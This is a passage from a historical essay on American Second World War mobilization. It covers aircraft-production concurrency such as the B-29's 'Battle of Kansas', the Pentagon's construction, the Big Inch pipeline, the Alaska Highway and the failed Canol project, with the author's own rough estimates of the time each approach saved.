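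Hiring beginners worked only because managers changed the jobs. Engineers broke assembly into simple steps that new workers could learn quickly, and put parts on rotating frames to make them easy to reach. They hung rivet guns from counterweights, which made the guns lighter to handle and let one person do some jobs that had needed two. Training a skilled aircraft mechanic took years, and careful planning could not shorten that much, so the plants reduced the number of mechanics they needed. Skilled supervisors remained scarce, and the Army Air Forces got many of them deferred from the draft.

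*The Production Record* calls it debatable whether the aircraft industry as a whole was ever short of labour. Estimates of the labour needed were too high, partly because labour hours per aircraft kept falling. A B-17 from Boeing's Seattle plant took 35,400 hours in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Employment began to fall in early 1944, as output was reaching its peak.

### The feasibility dispute

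In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943, and for very large numbers of ships, tanks and guns. Two economists at the War Production Board, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, who had helped create American national income statistics, thought the whole program was too large. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), they based their case on national output and the labour force.

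They reasoned that an economy's largest possible munitions output is roughly what it can produce with everyone at work, minus what civilians and other public and business uses need. If total output can reach $150 billion and the other uses need $80 billion, the services cannot get $90 billion of munitions, however many contracts they sign. Ordering too much also reduces the output of finished munitions, because it uses steel and labour on ships without engines and planes without propellers.

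A third economist, Stacy May, supported Kuznets and Nathan. According to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, their opponents were General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, Admiral Robinson, the head of Navy procurement, and Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. By the autumn of 1942 the economists' assumption of a fully employed economy had become realistic. *Regulating the Flow of Materials* says most slack disappeared between that spring and fall. In late 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the program for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

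| Target | Goal | Result | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 1942 | 60,000 | 47,675 | 79 percent |
| Aircraft, 1943 | 125,000 | 85,433 | 68 percent |
| Merchant shipping, 1942–43 (deadweight tons) | 24 million | over 27 million | over 113 percent |

The aircraft results are weaker evidence for the economists than they seem. After the cut, the services stopped trying to carry out the original 1943 program, so its failure can't show that it was impossible. A count of planes also ignores their growing weight. Several of the largest bomber plants were still starting up in 1943, so lead times, and not only the size of the economy, limited output. The shipping goal had also looked extravagant, and the yards beat it. But the economists' claim was about the total program, and a country can meet one very ambitious target within an impossible program if it gives that target enough steel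 and workers.

The dispute was also about timing. By 1944 plant capacity no longer limited munitions output, so a program that was impossible for 1943 might have been possible a year later.

### How much the early orders helped

British and French buying grew further after March 1940, when the Air Corps agreed to let the two countries buy its latest models, although this delayed its own deliveries. By September, British orders and planned purchases came to more than 14,000 planes. By February 1941 the two countries had committed $123 million to expand American plants and speed up production. This money paid for 6.3 million square feet of floor space and helped increase engine capacity about fourfold.

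The official history estimates that British and French money brought the peak of American production forward "by as much as a year". This is a historian's judgement, given without a calculation. A rough check gives a smaller figure of about five months. The industry had 25.5 million square feet of floor space in January 1941, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Without the 6.3 million square feet that British and French money added, it would have had about 19 million. At the rate the industry was growing, it would have needed about five months to make up the difference.

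Floor space doesn't capture all the benefit of the foreign orders. They also let companies start building up scarce management early, and kept factories expanding during the summer of 1940, when American buying had almost stopped. But some of this expansion would have happened anyway once American orders arrived. A head start of a year is therefore a plausible upper limit, and the figures more easily support something nearer half a year.

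Counting the head start also makes the mobilization look longer. Aircraft output peaked in March 1944, 27 months after Pearl Harbor, but almost four years after Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes and about six years after the first British and French orders.

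## Program histories: building aircraft before the design was finished

Early orders gave the aircraft companies a head start on factories, but they also needed designs to build. In peacetime the Air Corps tested a new type thoroughly before buying it in quantity. In the early 1940s it often ordered production, and paid for the plants, before the design was finished or tested. This practice is now called *concurrency*.

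### What overlap costs

Suppose that designing a new bomber, testing it, and building and equipping a factory for it each take two years and cost $100 million.

| | In sequence | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Years 1–2 | Years 1–2 |
| Testing | Years 3–4 | Years 2–3 |
| Factory and tools | Years 5–6 | Years 3–4 |
| Rework | None | First half of year 5 |
| First usable aircraft | After 6 years | After 4½ years |
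| Cost | $300 million | $350 million |

Overlapping the phases saves 18 months without shortening any of them. It costs $50 million in rework, because tests keep revealing faults after the factory has made tools to the old drawings.

More overlap doesn't always save more time. If the factory started another year earlier, at the beginning of year 2, it would be making tools for a half-finished design. If that raised the rework from six months to 18, the first usable aircraft would still arrive after 4½ years and the program would cost more.

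The buyer also loses more on the overlapped schedule if the design turns out to be useless. By the time the tests end, the buyer has spent half the factory money, compared with none on the sequential schedule.

### The B-29

The largest gamble of this kind was the B-29, the bomber that later attacked Japan from China and the Mariana Islands. It weighed about twice as much as the B-17 and had a pressurized cabin, remote-controlled gun turrets, and a new engine, the Wright R-3350. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, estimated that the Air Corps could not get it before 1945 by following normal procedure. He had reason to be pessimistic, because the Air Corps had ordered its previous giant bomber, the Douglas XB-19, in the mid-1930s, and that plane did not fly until 1941 and never went into production.

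Most of the dates below come from *The VLR Project*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces (VLR stands for "very long range"). The March 1944 visit comes from the Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas*, and the first arrival in Asia from *The Twentieth Air Force*, another chapter of the official history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November 1939 | Arnold asks permission to develop the bomber |
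| 6 September 1940 | The Air Corps orders prototypes from Boeing, and from Consolidated for a rival design |
| 17 May 1941 | The Air Corps authorizes Boeing to start production when ready |
| 21 September 1942 | The first prototype flies |
| 18 February 1943 | The second prototype catches fire and crashes |
| July 1943 | The first production aircraft leaves the factory |
| 9 March 1944 | Arnold visits Kansas and finds no B-29 ready to go overseas |
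| 2 April 1944 | The first B-29 lands in the China-Burma-India theater |
| 15 June 1944 | B-29s raid Japan for the first time |

When the Air Corps authorized production of the B-29, it had blueprints and a wooden mock-up. The plane first flew sixteen months later (*The VLR Project* gives six months, which doesn't fit its own dates). By then the Army had ordered more than 1,600, and companies were building or equipping factories for them in Washington State, Kansas, Georgia and Nebraska. The Army was risking materials as well as money, because one B-29 airframe took as much material as eleven P-51 fighters.

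In early test flights the engines often failed or caught fire, and the first prototype made only 22 flights in its first three months. In February 1943 a fire in the second prototype spread from the engines to the wing. The aircraft hit a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing the test pilot Edmund Allen, the ten men with him and about twenty people on the ground. Boeing lost its most experienced B-29 staff, and the program lost several months while engineers worked on the fire hazard. R. Ray Ortensie's Air Force history, *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*, reports that investigators found the engines defective and the manufacturer's quality control unacceptable.

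The third prototype made its first successful flights in June 1943, a month before the first production aircraft appeared. By then, testing had led to about 900 design changes, but the factories were already committed to the earlier drawings.

### The Battle of Kansas

Workers corrected faults on the production line as they found them, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas*, those corrections were hard to carry over to the other plants. New B-29s therefore flew straight from the factory to modification centres, which had to bring them up to combat standard. The centres were overloaded and had too few hangars, so mechanics did some of the work outdoors that winter.

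By January 1944 the factories had built 97 B-29s, of which 16 were fit to fly. On 9 March, Arnold arrived at the airfield at Salina, Kansas, and was told that none could leave for India the next day. He wrote that the program was "void of organization, management, and leadership", and nobody seemed to know where the missing parts were.

Arnold immediately put a general in charge and ordered contractors to send the missing parts first. Boeing sent 600 specialists from its Wichita factory, and Army mechanics flew in from a dozen states. About 150 bombers had left for Asia by the end of April.

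This drive removed an organizational delay that concurrency had created. The aircraft had been built, but they didn't match each other or the latest drawings, and the system for tracking parts had broken down. People with authority over every supplier cleared most of the backlog in five or six weeks.

The same effort could not fix the engine. Five B-29s crashed near Karachi in two days on the way to their bases, and engineers linked the failures to the heat. According to Ortensie, the Army's flight safety office traced 14 of the 29 crashes up to May 1944 directly to the engines and their systems. Faulty valves were among the causes, and engineers at Wright Field, the Army's aircraft test centre, partly blamed the pressure on the contractor to deliver.

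On the first raid against Japan, 68 bombers took off, and the 47 that reached the steelworks at Yawata did little damage. Seven aircraft were lost, most of them to mechanical or other operational failures. Many officers at headquarters regarded the campaign from China as a shakedown before heavier attacks from the Marianas, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

### How much time the gamble saved

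The B-17 illustrates the ordinary procedure. The Air Corps ordered thirteen about six months after the plane's first successful flight. On the same schedule, the B-29 production order would have come around March 1943.

The first production B-29 appeared in July 1943, 26 months after the production order. If the order had waited until March 1943, the same 26 months would have put the first aircraft in May 1945. That date is probably too late, because some of the 26 months were spent waiting for the design. Using 18 months instead, the wartime average for a new assembly plant to produce its first acceptable aircraft, gives September 1944. By these estimates, ordering production before the design was finished saved between 14 and 22 months.

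Concurrency saved less time in reaching combat, because the early aircraft weren't ready to fight. B-29s took eleven months to get from the factory to their first raid on Japan, at Yawata. If thoroughly tested bombers would have taken only six, concurrency brought that raid forward by 9 to 17 months. Without it, the first raid could have come as late as November 1945, after Japan had surrendered.

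Concurrency removed the wait for contracts, buildings and tools that would otherwise have begun only after testing. It did not shorten flight testing and did little to shorten work on the R-3350 engine. For three years after the first production order in 1941, the Army's efforts to correct and improve the engine affected plans for using the bomber.

Some of the engine delay was avoidable. According to HistoryNet, the manufacturer, Wright, decided in 1939 to develop the Tornado, a 42-cylinder engine for a fighter that never entered service, and the project took engineers away from the R-3350. Moving them back was an organizational remedy. But running an engine until it fails, finding out why and making a better part is a process delay, which extra factories can't shorten.

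The program is usually said to have cost $3 billion, the figure in its nickname, "the three-billion-dollar gamble". Ortensie ranks it as the most expensive weapons project of the war, ahead of the atomic bomb. The $3 billion comes to about $800,000 for each of the 3,763 aircraft delivered by August 1945. They were little more than 1 percent of American military aircraft but took nearly 7 percent of the $45 billion aircraft budget.

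### Other gambles

The Air Corps bought two types of medium bomber without waiting for an experimental prototype. It ordered the Martin B-26 off the drawing board in September 1939, and the first one flew 14 months later. Production started in early 1941, at about the same time as production of the other type, the North American B-25.

*AAF Aircraft of World War II*, also from the official history, describes very different outcomes for two companies that used the same shortcut in the same years. Pilots liked the B-25 from the start, but the B-26 had so many accidents that they named it the "Widow Maker". The Army suspended production of the B-26 in the spring of 1942, had Martin fit a larger wing, and twice more that year considered scrapping the aircraft. It did well once crews had more training.

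The Consolidated B-32, the rival design from 1940, was insurance in case the B-29 failed. It first flew two weeks before the B-29, but its tests exposed aerodynamic faults that required a redesigned tail. The government's aeronautical research committee had predicted in 1942 that the bomber would fail. The Army nevertheless ordered almost 2,000, received 118 by the end of August 1945 and used 15 in combat. A second design lowers the chance of ending up with nothing but doesn't make the first arrive sooner, and in this case the second was never needed.

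### The P-51 and its engine

North American Aviation designed the P-51 Mustang fighter in 1940 for the British, who had asked for the older P-40. The prototype flew before the end of the year, and production began in the second half of 1941. This speed is limited evidence of how fast development could be in general, because the company used technical data from work that the P-40's maker had done on improving that aircraft, and it had no radically new equipment to invent.

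The result was an excellent fighter at low altitude, but its Allison engine lost power higher up, where the heavy bombers flew. The British therefore used it to support ground troops. The Army Air Forces had planned around two other fighters and took little interest beyond asking for two free aircraft.

In the autumn of 1942 an American attaché in London, Major Thomas Hitchcock, recommended "cross-breeding" the P-51 Mustang with the British Merlin 61 engine. By November the Merlin-powered Mustang was in tests and the Army had about 2,200 on order. The new engine required so much redesign that it delayed production through the winter. The first American group with P-51s reached Britain in November 1943. They escorted bombers 490 miles to Kiel on 13 December and were flying to Berlin by March 1944.

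The P-51 therefore took more than three years to go from design to escorting bombers, and thirteen months of that came after the large order for the Merlin version. The P-47 fighter, designed the same year, reached combat in April 1943, so the P-51's quick prototype didn't give it a lead.

After the war Arnold admitted that it was "the Air Force's own fault" that the P-51 had not come into use earlier. Prewar Air Corps planners had assumed that bombers could defend themselves, so they saw no need for a long-range escort. This organizational delay probably accounts for less of the lost time than Arnold suggested. As with the B-29, the airframe was ready before the right engine, and the Merlin 61 entered British service only in 1942.

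### Why designs could not be frozen

A car company could fix a model for a year and build its tools around it. In 1940 the aircraft manufacturers asked the government to let them do the same, and the Air Corps hoped to build its expansion around a few proven types. The difficulty, as General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had told Congress that January, was that "there is always a later type being manufactured." According to *Production Planning and Organization*, the Air Corps even delayed some of its deliveries to get newer models.

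Combat made changes unavoidable. Crews wanted more armour, guns and range, and aircraft going to the desert needed different equipment from those going to the Arctic. The largest gain was in range. The B-17's fuel capacity rose from 1,700 gallons to more than 3,600, and the P-38 fighter's rose from 310 to 1,010. The B-17's armament also grew from five machine guns to twelve. Improving existing types gave the air force better performance years before new designs could have.

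The changes took engineering time as well as factory time. North American spent about two million engineering hours over five years redesigning the B-25. When Chrysler built an aircraft engine designed by another company, it had to incorporate more than 6,000 changes, which led to nearly 50,000 change orders.

### Building in blocks

Manufacturers could not stop the line for every change, so they built aircraft in *blocks* of identical planes and introduced the changes that arrived during one block together at the start of the next. The Army added a block number to the model name, so a P-51D-5 and a P-51D-10 were the same fighter with different sets of changes.

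The size of the block is a compromise. Suppose that switching to a new block disrupts the line at a cost of 40,000 labour hours. Suppose also that one important change arrives for every 50 aircraft built, and that adding it to a finished aircraft takes 100 hours. With blocks of B aircraft, a change waits on average for half a block, so B/2 aircraft need correcting afterwards. The extra hours per aircraft are

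40,000 / B + (1/50) × 100 × B/2 = 40,000 / B + B

| Aircraft in each block | Disruption per aircraft (hours) | Later correction per aircraft (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |

Blocks of 200 require the fewest extra hours in this invented case. If changes arrived four times as often, the best size would fall to 100 aircraft and the extra hours would double to 800. An untested design produces changes much faster than a mature one, which is one reason the B-29 was so hard to build in volume.

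### Modification centres

In 1941 an American general visiting Britain saw British depots struggling to alter aircraft that had just arrived from the United States. The Army first hoped the manufacturers would run centres for this work, but they were too busy, so airlines, which had maintenance shops, took it on. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and twelve were working by July.

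According to *The Production Record*, 28 centres eventually operated, though never all at once. The government spent $100 million on 21 of them, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. Army depots did similar work at home and overseas.

Modification centres let the assembly lines run steadily, but the work was inefficient because mechanics had to take apart finished aircraft to reach places that had been open on the line. Fitting a part could take minutes in the factory and hundreds of hours at a centre. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

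Reports put the centres' share of all labour on military aircraft at 25 to 50 percent, which the official figures make hard to believe as an average. Almost 2.1 million people worked on aircraft at the peak. To make up even a quarter of the combined workforce, the centres would have needed about 700,000 people, some fifteen times the number they employed. The official history also gives a range of a dozen to many hundred hours of work per aircraft at the centres, and even nearly a thousand hours would be only about 5 percent of what a B-17 took to build in January 1944. The higher percentages could be right for particular models, or for periods of large changes.

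Production figures include aircraft that were not yet ready for combat, because the Army counted an aircraft as accepted when it left the factory, although it might still need weeks of work at the centres. By the summer of 1944, output was high enough for the Army to risk some delay, and manufacturers began to make more of the changes on the assembly line.

### Aircraft from before Pearl Harbor

Historians often say that nearly every American combat aircraft built in large numbers was designed before Pearl Harbor. According to the official history, every aircraft the Army Air Forces fought with was in production or under development by 7 December 1941. Aircraft rarely took less than three years to go from conception to combat, and often took five or more, despite "intensive efforts" to shorten the process, and the newest types fit this pattern.

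| Aircraft | Design began | First flight | First combat | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-47 fighter | 1940 | May 1941 | April 1943 | 3 years |
| P-61 night fighter | November 1940 | May 1942 | By early June 1944 | 3½ years |
| A-26 attack bomber | January 1941 | July 1942 | 1944 | 3 to 4 years |
| B-29 | Early 1940 | September 1942 | June 1944 | 4½ years |
| B-32 | Early 1940 | September 1942 | Summer 1945 | 5½ years |

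The claim holds, but partly because of the war's length. Japan surrendered 44 months after Pearl Harbor. If an aircraft needed at least 36 months, only a design begun in the first eight months of the war could have fought, and it would have arrived in small numbers at the very end. So the absence of later designs shows that nobody got development well below three years, but not that doing so was impossible.

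The Army also could have tried harder to speed up development. In June 1940 Arnold gave first priority to building existing types and told his staff to put off research. That summer manufacturers complained that development work was taking engineers away from production, and in September he ordered more postponements, according to *The Quest for Better Weapons*. The policy delayed the P-47, among other projects. Arnold eased it within a year, but quantity often took priority until 1943. Giving new designs first claim on the best engineers might have shortened development further, though engines and flight tests would still have set a limit.

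Production responded far more to money and effort. Factories built 532 P-47s in 1942, 4,428 in 1943 and more than 7,000 in 1944, a thirteenfold increase in two years. Even so, most American types took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all then took more than another year to reach the five-hundredth. A country that started the war without usable designs could have built the factories but would have had no modern aircraft to make in them until about 1943 or 1944.

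## Program histories: the Pentagon, the Big Inch pipeline and the Alaska Highway

The Army overlapped design and construction for buildings as well as bombers. The risk was smaller for buildings, because an office building needs no flight tests and a builder can usually knock down a wall that turns out wrong. The best-documented case is the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon

In the summer of 1941 the War Department had 24,000 people in 17 buildings around Washington and was still hiring. On the evening of Thursday 17 July, General Somervell, then in charge of Army construction, told his engineers and architects to bring him plans by Monday morning for an air-conditioned building that would hold 40,000 people. The dates below come from Goldberg (1992), *The Pentagon*, a history published by the Defense Department.

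| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July 1941 | Somervell asks for a plan |
| 14 August 1941 | The Senate votes the money, after the House |
| 25 August 1941 | Roosevelt signs the appropriation and reserves the right to pick the site |
| 11 September 1941 | Contractors break ground |
| 30 April 1942 | The first 300 employees move in |
| July 1942 | Somervell orders a full fifth floor |
| 15 January 1943 | Official completion |

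The decision took eight weeks, even though two official planning bodies objected that the building would spoil the surroundings of Arlington Cemetery. Roosevelt moved the site about three quarters of a mile and told Somervell to halve the building's capacity, but Somervell drew up a building four fifths the size of the original. When he reported to Roosevelt on 10 October, a thousand men were at work and hundreds of concrete piles were in the ground, and Roosevelt accepted the size.

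Full-scale design work had started on 8 August, so the architects were only five weeks ahead of the builders, instead of the many months that were normal for a large building. Design and construction could overlap because the contractors finished one of the five sides at a time and needed only the drawings for the part they were working on. Machines ran around the clock to print up to 30,000 sheets of drawings a week, but drawings were still the main bottleneck. The architect in charge of specifications called his group the "historical records" section, because the builders had often used a different material by the time his instructions appeared.

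The Pentagon's design staff finished most of its work by 1 June 1942, a month after the first employees had moved in. Design took about ten months and construction 16, which would have totaled 26 months if one had followed the other. The project took 17 months from the start of full design work to completion, so the overlap saved about nine months. The true saving may be smaller, since the architects might have finished sooner without builders waiting for them.

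Using reinforced concrete kept the Pentagon from having to wait for steel. Goldberg estimates that concrete walls saved 38,000 tons of it, more than a battleship needed, and that concrete ramps in place of passenger elevators saved more. Dredgers took 680,000 tons of sand and gravel from the bottom of the Potomac beside the site. According to ENR's *Construction History*, officers also met barges carrying gravel to private customers and requisitioned them on the spot. But the building took 435,000 cubic yards of concrete and the plant on the site could mix 3,000 a day, so mixing alone would have taken 145 days at full capacity. Each floor also had to harden before it could carry the next, though several sections were under way at once, so crews could presumably work elsewhere in the meantime.

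More labour made a large difference at the Pentagon after Pearl Harbor. On 1 December 1941 the site had 4,000 men in three shifts, 3,000 of them on the first, and they had been completing little more than 1 percent of the building a month. By the end of August 1942 the building was 80 percent complete, an average of more than 8 percent a month since December. The workforce peaked at 13,000 according to ENR, or perhaps 15,000 according to Goldberg. That is three to four times the December figure, so extra workers account for only part of the faster progress. Much of the rest probably came from having the foundations and more of the drawings finished.

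The War Department got its first usable space in the Pentagon less than eight months after groundbreaking, half the time the whole building took. A million square feet were ready by the end of May 1942, and 22,000 people worked there by December. Staff put up with water and power failures, and in one office they had to jump over their desks when a wall collapsed and wet cement poured in.

Even so, the Pentagon ran behind Somervell's schedule. He had asked for 500,000 square feet by 1 March 1942 and the whole building by 1 September. But he had enlarged the building by more than half along the way. Adding the fifth floor, which meant tearing off some finished roofing, was the main cause of the later delay.

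The speed of construction probably caused some worker deaths. Eight workers died between the start of construction and the end of August 1942, seven of them in accidents. In the first months the accident rate was four times that of Army construction as a whole, and hiring full-time safety engineers did not measurably lower it.

How much time the emergency saved depends on how long the Pentagon would normally have taken. *Construction to Completion (1943)*, an account that credits the Army's Corps of Engineers, puts the normal time for such a building at four years. The previous War Department headquarters supports a long estimate, since the government planned it in 1938 and opened it in June 1941, and it had only about a twelfth of the Pentagon's floor space. But private builders designed the Empire State Building in six months and built it in less than 15, finishing in 1931. They took at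 most 21 months, in peacetime, for a third of the Pentagon's floor space. The Pentagon was built very fast by government standards, mostly because there was less organizational delay, but compared with the best private practice of the time it was remarkable mainly for its size.

### The Big Inch

Before the war, ships carried almost all of the oil used on the East Coast. Finney (1943), in *The "Big Inch" Pipe Line*, says the industry foresaw a shortage long before Pearl Harbor, because convoys would slow tankers and the government would send some of them elsewhere. The remedy was a 24-inch pipeline from Texas that would carry 300,000 barrels a day, about 15 times as much as the eight-inch lines that were then standard for long distances.

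The main source for the Big Inch's construction is *The Big Inch and Little Big Inch Pipelines* (2000), written for Texas Eastern Transmission, which bought the line after the war. The account of the 1941 refusal of steel comes from *Inch Oil Pipelines*, a page on Global Energy Monitor's wiki.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 1940 | Harold Ickes, Secretary of the Interior, tells Roosevelt that an emergency might make the pipeline necessary |
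| September 1941 | Oil companies have a preliminary design, but a federal board refuses the steel |
| 10 June 1942 | The War Production Board allots steel for the first leg, from Longview, Texas, to Norris City, Illinois |
| 3 August 1942 | Crews begin laying pipe |
| 26 October 1942 | The government approves steel for the second leg, to the East Coast |
| 13 February 1943 | Oil reaches Norris City |
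| 14 August 1943 | Oil reaches the Philadelphia area |

Almost 23 months passed between Ickes's letter and the first allotment of steel, and another 14 passed before oil reached Philadelphia. The second leg required more persuasion, and Time credited its steel to "16 months of figuring, warning, prodding" by Ickes.

Besides steel, opposition from oil companies and railroads was an obstacle. UVA Today's *Pipelines Are Controversial Now, But One of the First Big Ones Helped* reports that oil companies balked because they expected a pipeline to double the 16-cent cost of shipping a barrel from Texas to New York. Railroads opposed pipelines in general. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Pipelines and defense*, they and their unions had kept a fuel pipeline to Atlanta unfinished, helped by the Georgia legislature, which would not give the builders the power of compulsory purchase. Congress gave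 defence pipelines that power in July 1941.

Part of the 23-month wait reflected a reasonable bet that the pipeline was not worth its steel, rather than organizational delay. Ickes himself had written that the line might not be economically sound in peacetime, and its two legs needed about 360,000 tons of steel that ships and factories could use. The case for it grew stronger in early 1942, when German submarines sank 46 tankers off the American coasts in three months. If the board had approved the steel in September 1941 and construction had taken the same 14 months, oil would have reached Philadelphia in November 1942, nine months sooner than it did but still after the submarines had left American waters that July.

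In the meantime, the railroads carried far more oil than anyone had expected. They moved 5,000 barrels a day eastward in the spring of 1941, 140,000 that October and a million by July 1943, more than three times what the Big Inch could carry. Using existing tank cars increased deliveries faster than any new construction could.

### Laying pipe at eight places at once

Once the steel was available, the builders started work before the paperwork was finished. Survey parties went out on 23 June 1942, two days before the nonprofit company that would run the project legally existed. Its two managers wrote the specifications in a hotel room in Little Rock and bought office furniture with their own money, and contractors went into the field without signed contracts. Crews were laying pipe less than eight weeks after the steel allotment.

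A pipeline is easy to divide among crews working at the same time. The company split the 530 miles to Norris City into eight sections, each with a crew of 300 to 400 men, and hired 18 separate crews for the river crossings. By 10 October they had laid 260 miles in 68 days, which is nearly four miles a day, or about half a mile for each of the eight main crews. At this rate a single crew would have needed about three years for the first leg, while eight crews needed less than five months. Over the whole program, more than 16,000 men worked for 82 contractors.

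Work that could not be split up took longer. Blasting and clearing the trench under the Mississippi and laying the pipe in it took nearly eleven weeks. On 29 December, two days before the crew would have finished, a flood tore away about 600 feet of pipe. The crew relaid it by 20 January, which completed the first leg.

The pumping stations came later still, and much of the delay was avoidable. Crews didn't start building them until 1 November 1942, because the company had trouble getting the land. The pumps and valves had to be designed, and the factories that made them had given the orders low priority. The storage tanks were late too, partly because West Coast shipyards had hired away the skilled labour. When oil reached Norris City in February, the "complete" pipeline carried 60,000 barrels a day, a fifth of its intended load. The flow rose to 200,000 in April, when the last stations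 on that leg were ready.

Texas Eastern Transmission also gives two dates for the last weld: 19 July 1943, at a ceremony, and 14 August. Its dates for the first oil at the New Jersey refineries are seven weeks apart. The builders did not expect full flow until around November.

The builders did not save much time by lowering standards. They substituted wood for steel in some pump houses, but they coated and wrapped the pipe against corrosion, an expensive step that an emergency line could have done without. Quality did slip on the Little Big Inch, a second line along much of the route that carried gasoline and other fuels. Its pipe was defective, and the maker later refunded millions of dollars. Crews made the last weld in December 1943, but the line still had to undergo water tests. These exposed bad welds on the eastern part, which lengthened the delay, and the line went into full operation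 only in March 1944.

Crews could build much faster when the work didn't have to last. After a flood broke the Big Inch at Little Rock, they laid a temporary detour in 99 hours, according to the Truman Library's *Emergency pipeline*. They ran it through barnyards and cotton fields and over the river on a railroad bridge.

Officials announced in July 1943 that the Big Inch had cost $75 million, below the estimate of $95 million, although some pumping stations were still unfinished. Texas Eastern Transmission's history gives no figure for deaths.

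### The Alaska Highway

The Alaska Highway is famous because the Army is supposed to have built it in eight months. American and Canadian commissions had studied a road to Alaska in the 1930s, but the Army had seen little military value in it. Pearl Harbor changed the Army's view, because the Japanese navy might cut the sea route. Roosevelt approved the road in February 1942, and the first engineers reached the railhead at Dawson Creek, British Columbia, in March. Officials opened the road on 20 November at a ceremony beside Kluane Lake in the Yukon. The commonly quoted figures are about 1,500 miles of road, more than 10,000 soldiers and a total cost of around $138 million. About a third of the soldiers were Black and served in segregated regiments.

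Seven regiments built the Alaska Highway outwards from several points instead of from the two ends. Some started near Dawson Creek and at Fort Nelson. Others worked in both directions from Whitehorse, which they could reach by rail from the coast, and another came in from the Alaskan side. Each starting point needed its own supply route, and the route to Fort Nelson was a frozen trail usable only in winter. The regiment going there had to haul in its machines and months of supplies before the spring thaw. If it had arrived a few weeks later, it would have lost much of the building season.

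The worst physical obstacle was permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. Bulldozers scraped off the trees and moss, as they would have farther south, and exposed ice-rich soil to the summer sun. The ice melted and trucks sank into the mud. The engineers learned to leave the moss in place as insulation, lay logs side by side across it and spread gravel on top. This was slow, but a roadbed cut straight into the soil would have failed however many men worked on it.

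The Alaska Highway was "finished in eight months" in the sense that a truck could drive from one end to the other in late 1942. Much of the road was a rough, narrow track with steep grades and temporary timber bridges. The spring thaw of 1943 swept away many of the bridges and closed long stretches. Civilian contractors under the federal Public Roads Administration spent that year widening and rerouting the road, replacing bridges and adding gravel, and they finished most of this work in the autumn. A military road that trucks could use all year took about 20 months from approval, two and a half times the eight-month figure.

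Lower standards therefore explain much of how the road was finished in eight months. They were sensible because the first track let the contractors bring in machinery for the better road. The builders also saved time by working at several points at once and using many soldiers, and Canada helped by providing the land and letting them take timber and gravel. The work was dangerous, and twelve soldiers drowned in May 1942 when their improvised raft sank on Charlie Lake.

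### Rules, land and overruns

Suspending procedures saved time mostly by letting other work overlap. A contractor can't bid a fixed price for a building whose design is unfinished. The Pentagon's contractors worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, so they could start with a few drawings and receive the rest as they built. Somervell had picked them by 25 July 1941, before either house of Congress had voted. The government carried the risk of the overlap, as it did for the bomber plants.

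Ordinary procedure returned whenever an interested party could insist on it. In October 1941 the Pentagon's builders requested bids on steel and wooden windows. Makers of wooden frames complained that the specifications favoured steel, and another federal office made the Army request new bids. Steel won on 18 November, several weeks later. The Big Inch got no general exemption from the draft boards or the food-rationing boards, and a restaurant that fed pipeline crews in Ohio used up the next month's ration points in advance.

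The government relaxed the usual rules on land more for some projects than for others. It already owned about half of the Pentagon's 583 acres. It took as many as 150 homes for the rest of the site and its roads, and offered trailers to families who had to leave at very short notice. The Big Inch needed about 7,500 agreements with owners and tenants, and its builders went to court for only some 300 parcels, or roughly one in 25. The threat of condemnation may have helped persuade other owners and tenants, but the builders acquired most of the land through ordinary negotiation.

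The Pentagon's cost rose well above the first estimate, although by the Army's account speed was a minor reason. Somervell had told Congress that about five million square feet would cost $35 million. The building alone came to $49.7 million for 6.24 million square feet, or about $8 a square foot instead of $7. The total was $63 million with the heating plant, parking and access roads, and about $85 million with the surrounding highways as well. In April 1942 the Army expected to spend an extra $14.25 million, and attributed $2.47 million of it to faster construction and $7.45 million to Roosevelt's change of site. The Army made these estimates while critics in Congress were attacking the project, so they may understate the cost of building faster.

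Congress probably saved more time by not contesting the Pentagon's cost overrun than any of the engineering economies lost. In May 1942 Somervell told the appropriations committees that he would cover the 40 percent overrun with money left over from other projects, and they took no action. In peacetime an overrun that large could have stopped the work while Congress argued about it.

### Canol

Somervell used the same methods on a project that failed. At the end of April 1942, after very little study, he ordered a pipeline from the oil field at Norman Wells, in Canada's Northwest Territories, to a new refinery at Whitehorse. The project, called Canol for "Canadian oil", was meant to supply fuel for the Alaska Highway and the airfields along it. The line had to cross about 600 miles of mostly roadless country and a mountain range, and Somervell wanted it working by October.

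Oil reached Whitehorse in the spring of 1944, about a year and a half late, and the Army closed the refinery about a year later. The scheme, which included several other fuel lines, cost around $134 million. That was nearly twice the announced cost of the Big Inch, although the scheme's crude oil line was designed to carry only about 3,000 barrels a day, a hundredth of the Big Inch's capacity. Truman's committee condemned the project.

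Canol had many of the advantages people credit for the successes, including government money, urgency, thousands of workers and a powerful sponsor. But heavy supplies could come down the Mackenzie River only in the few ice-free months, so a shipment that missed the summer could wait most of a year. The builders also ordered pipe before anyone had properly surveyed the mountain route. The Big Inch, by contrast, had an aerial survey and a preliminary design by September 1941, nine months before it had any steel.

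## Comparisons: other countries, the previous war and the whole economy

The shipyards, bomber plants and pipelines all drew on the American economy, which in 1940 had millions of idle workers and the world's largest car industry, and was out of range of enemy bombers. Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union expanded arms production in the same years without some or all of these advantages. The United States had tried a similar expansion in 1917, but most of the output came too late for the war.

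### Idle workers and car factories

The American economy had slack well into the expansion. According to Gropman, 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, despite foreign orders and Lend-Lease, while Germany had long since put its unemployed to work building arms and infrastructure.

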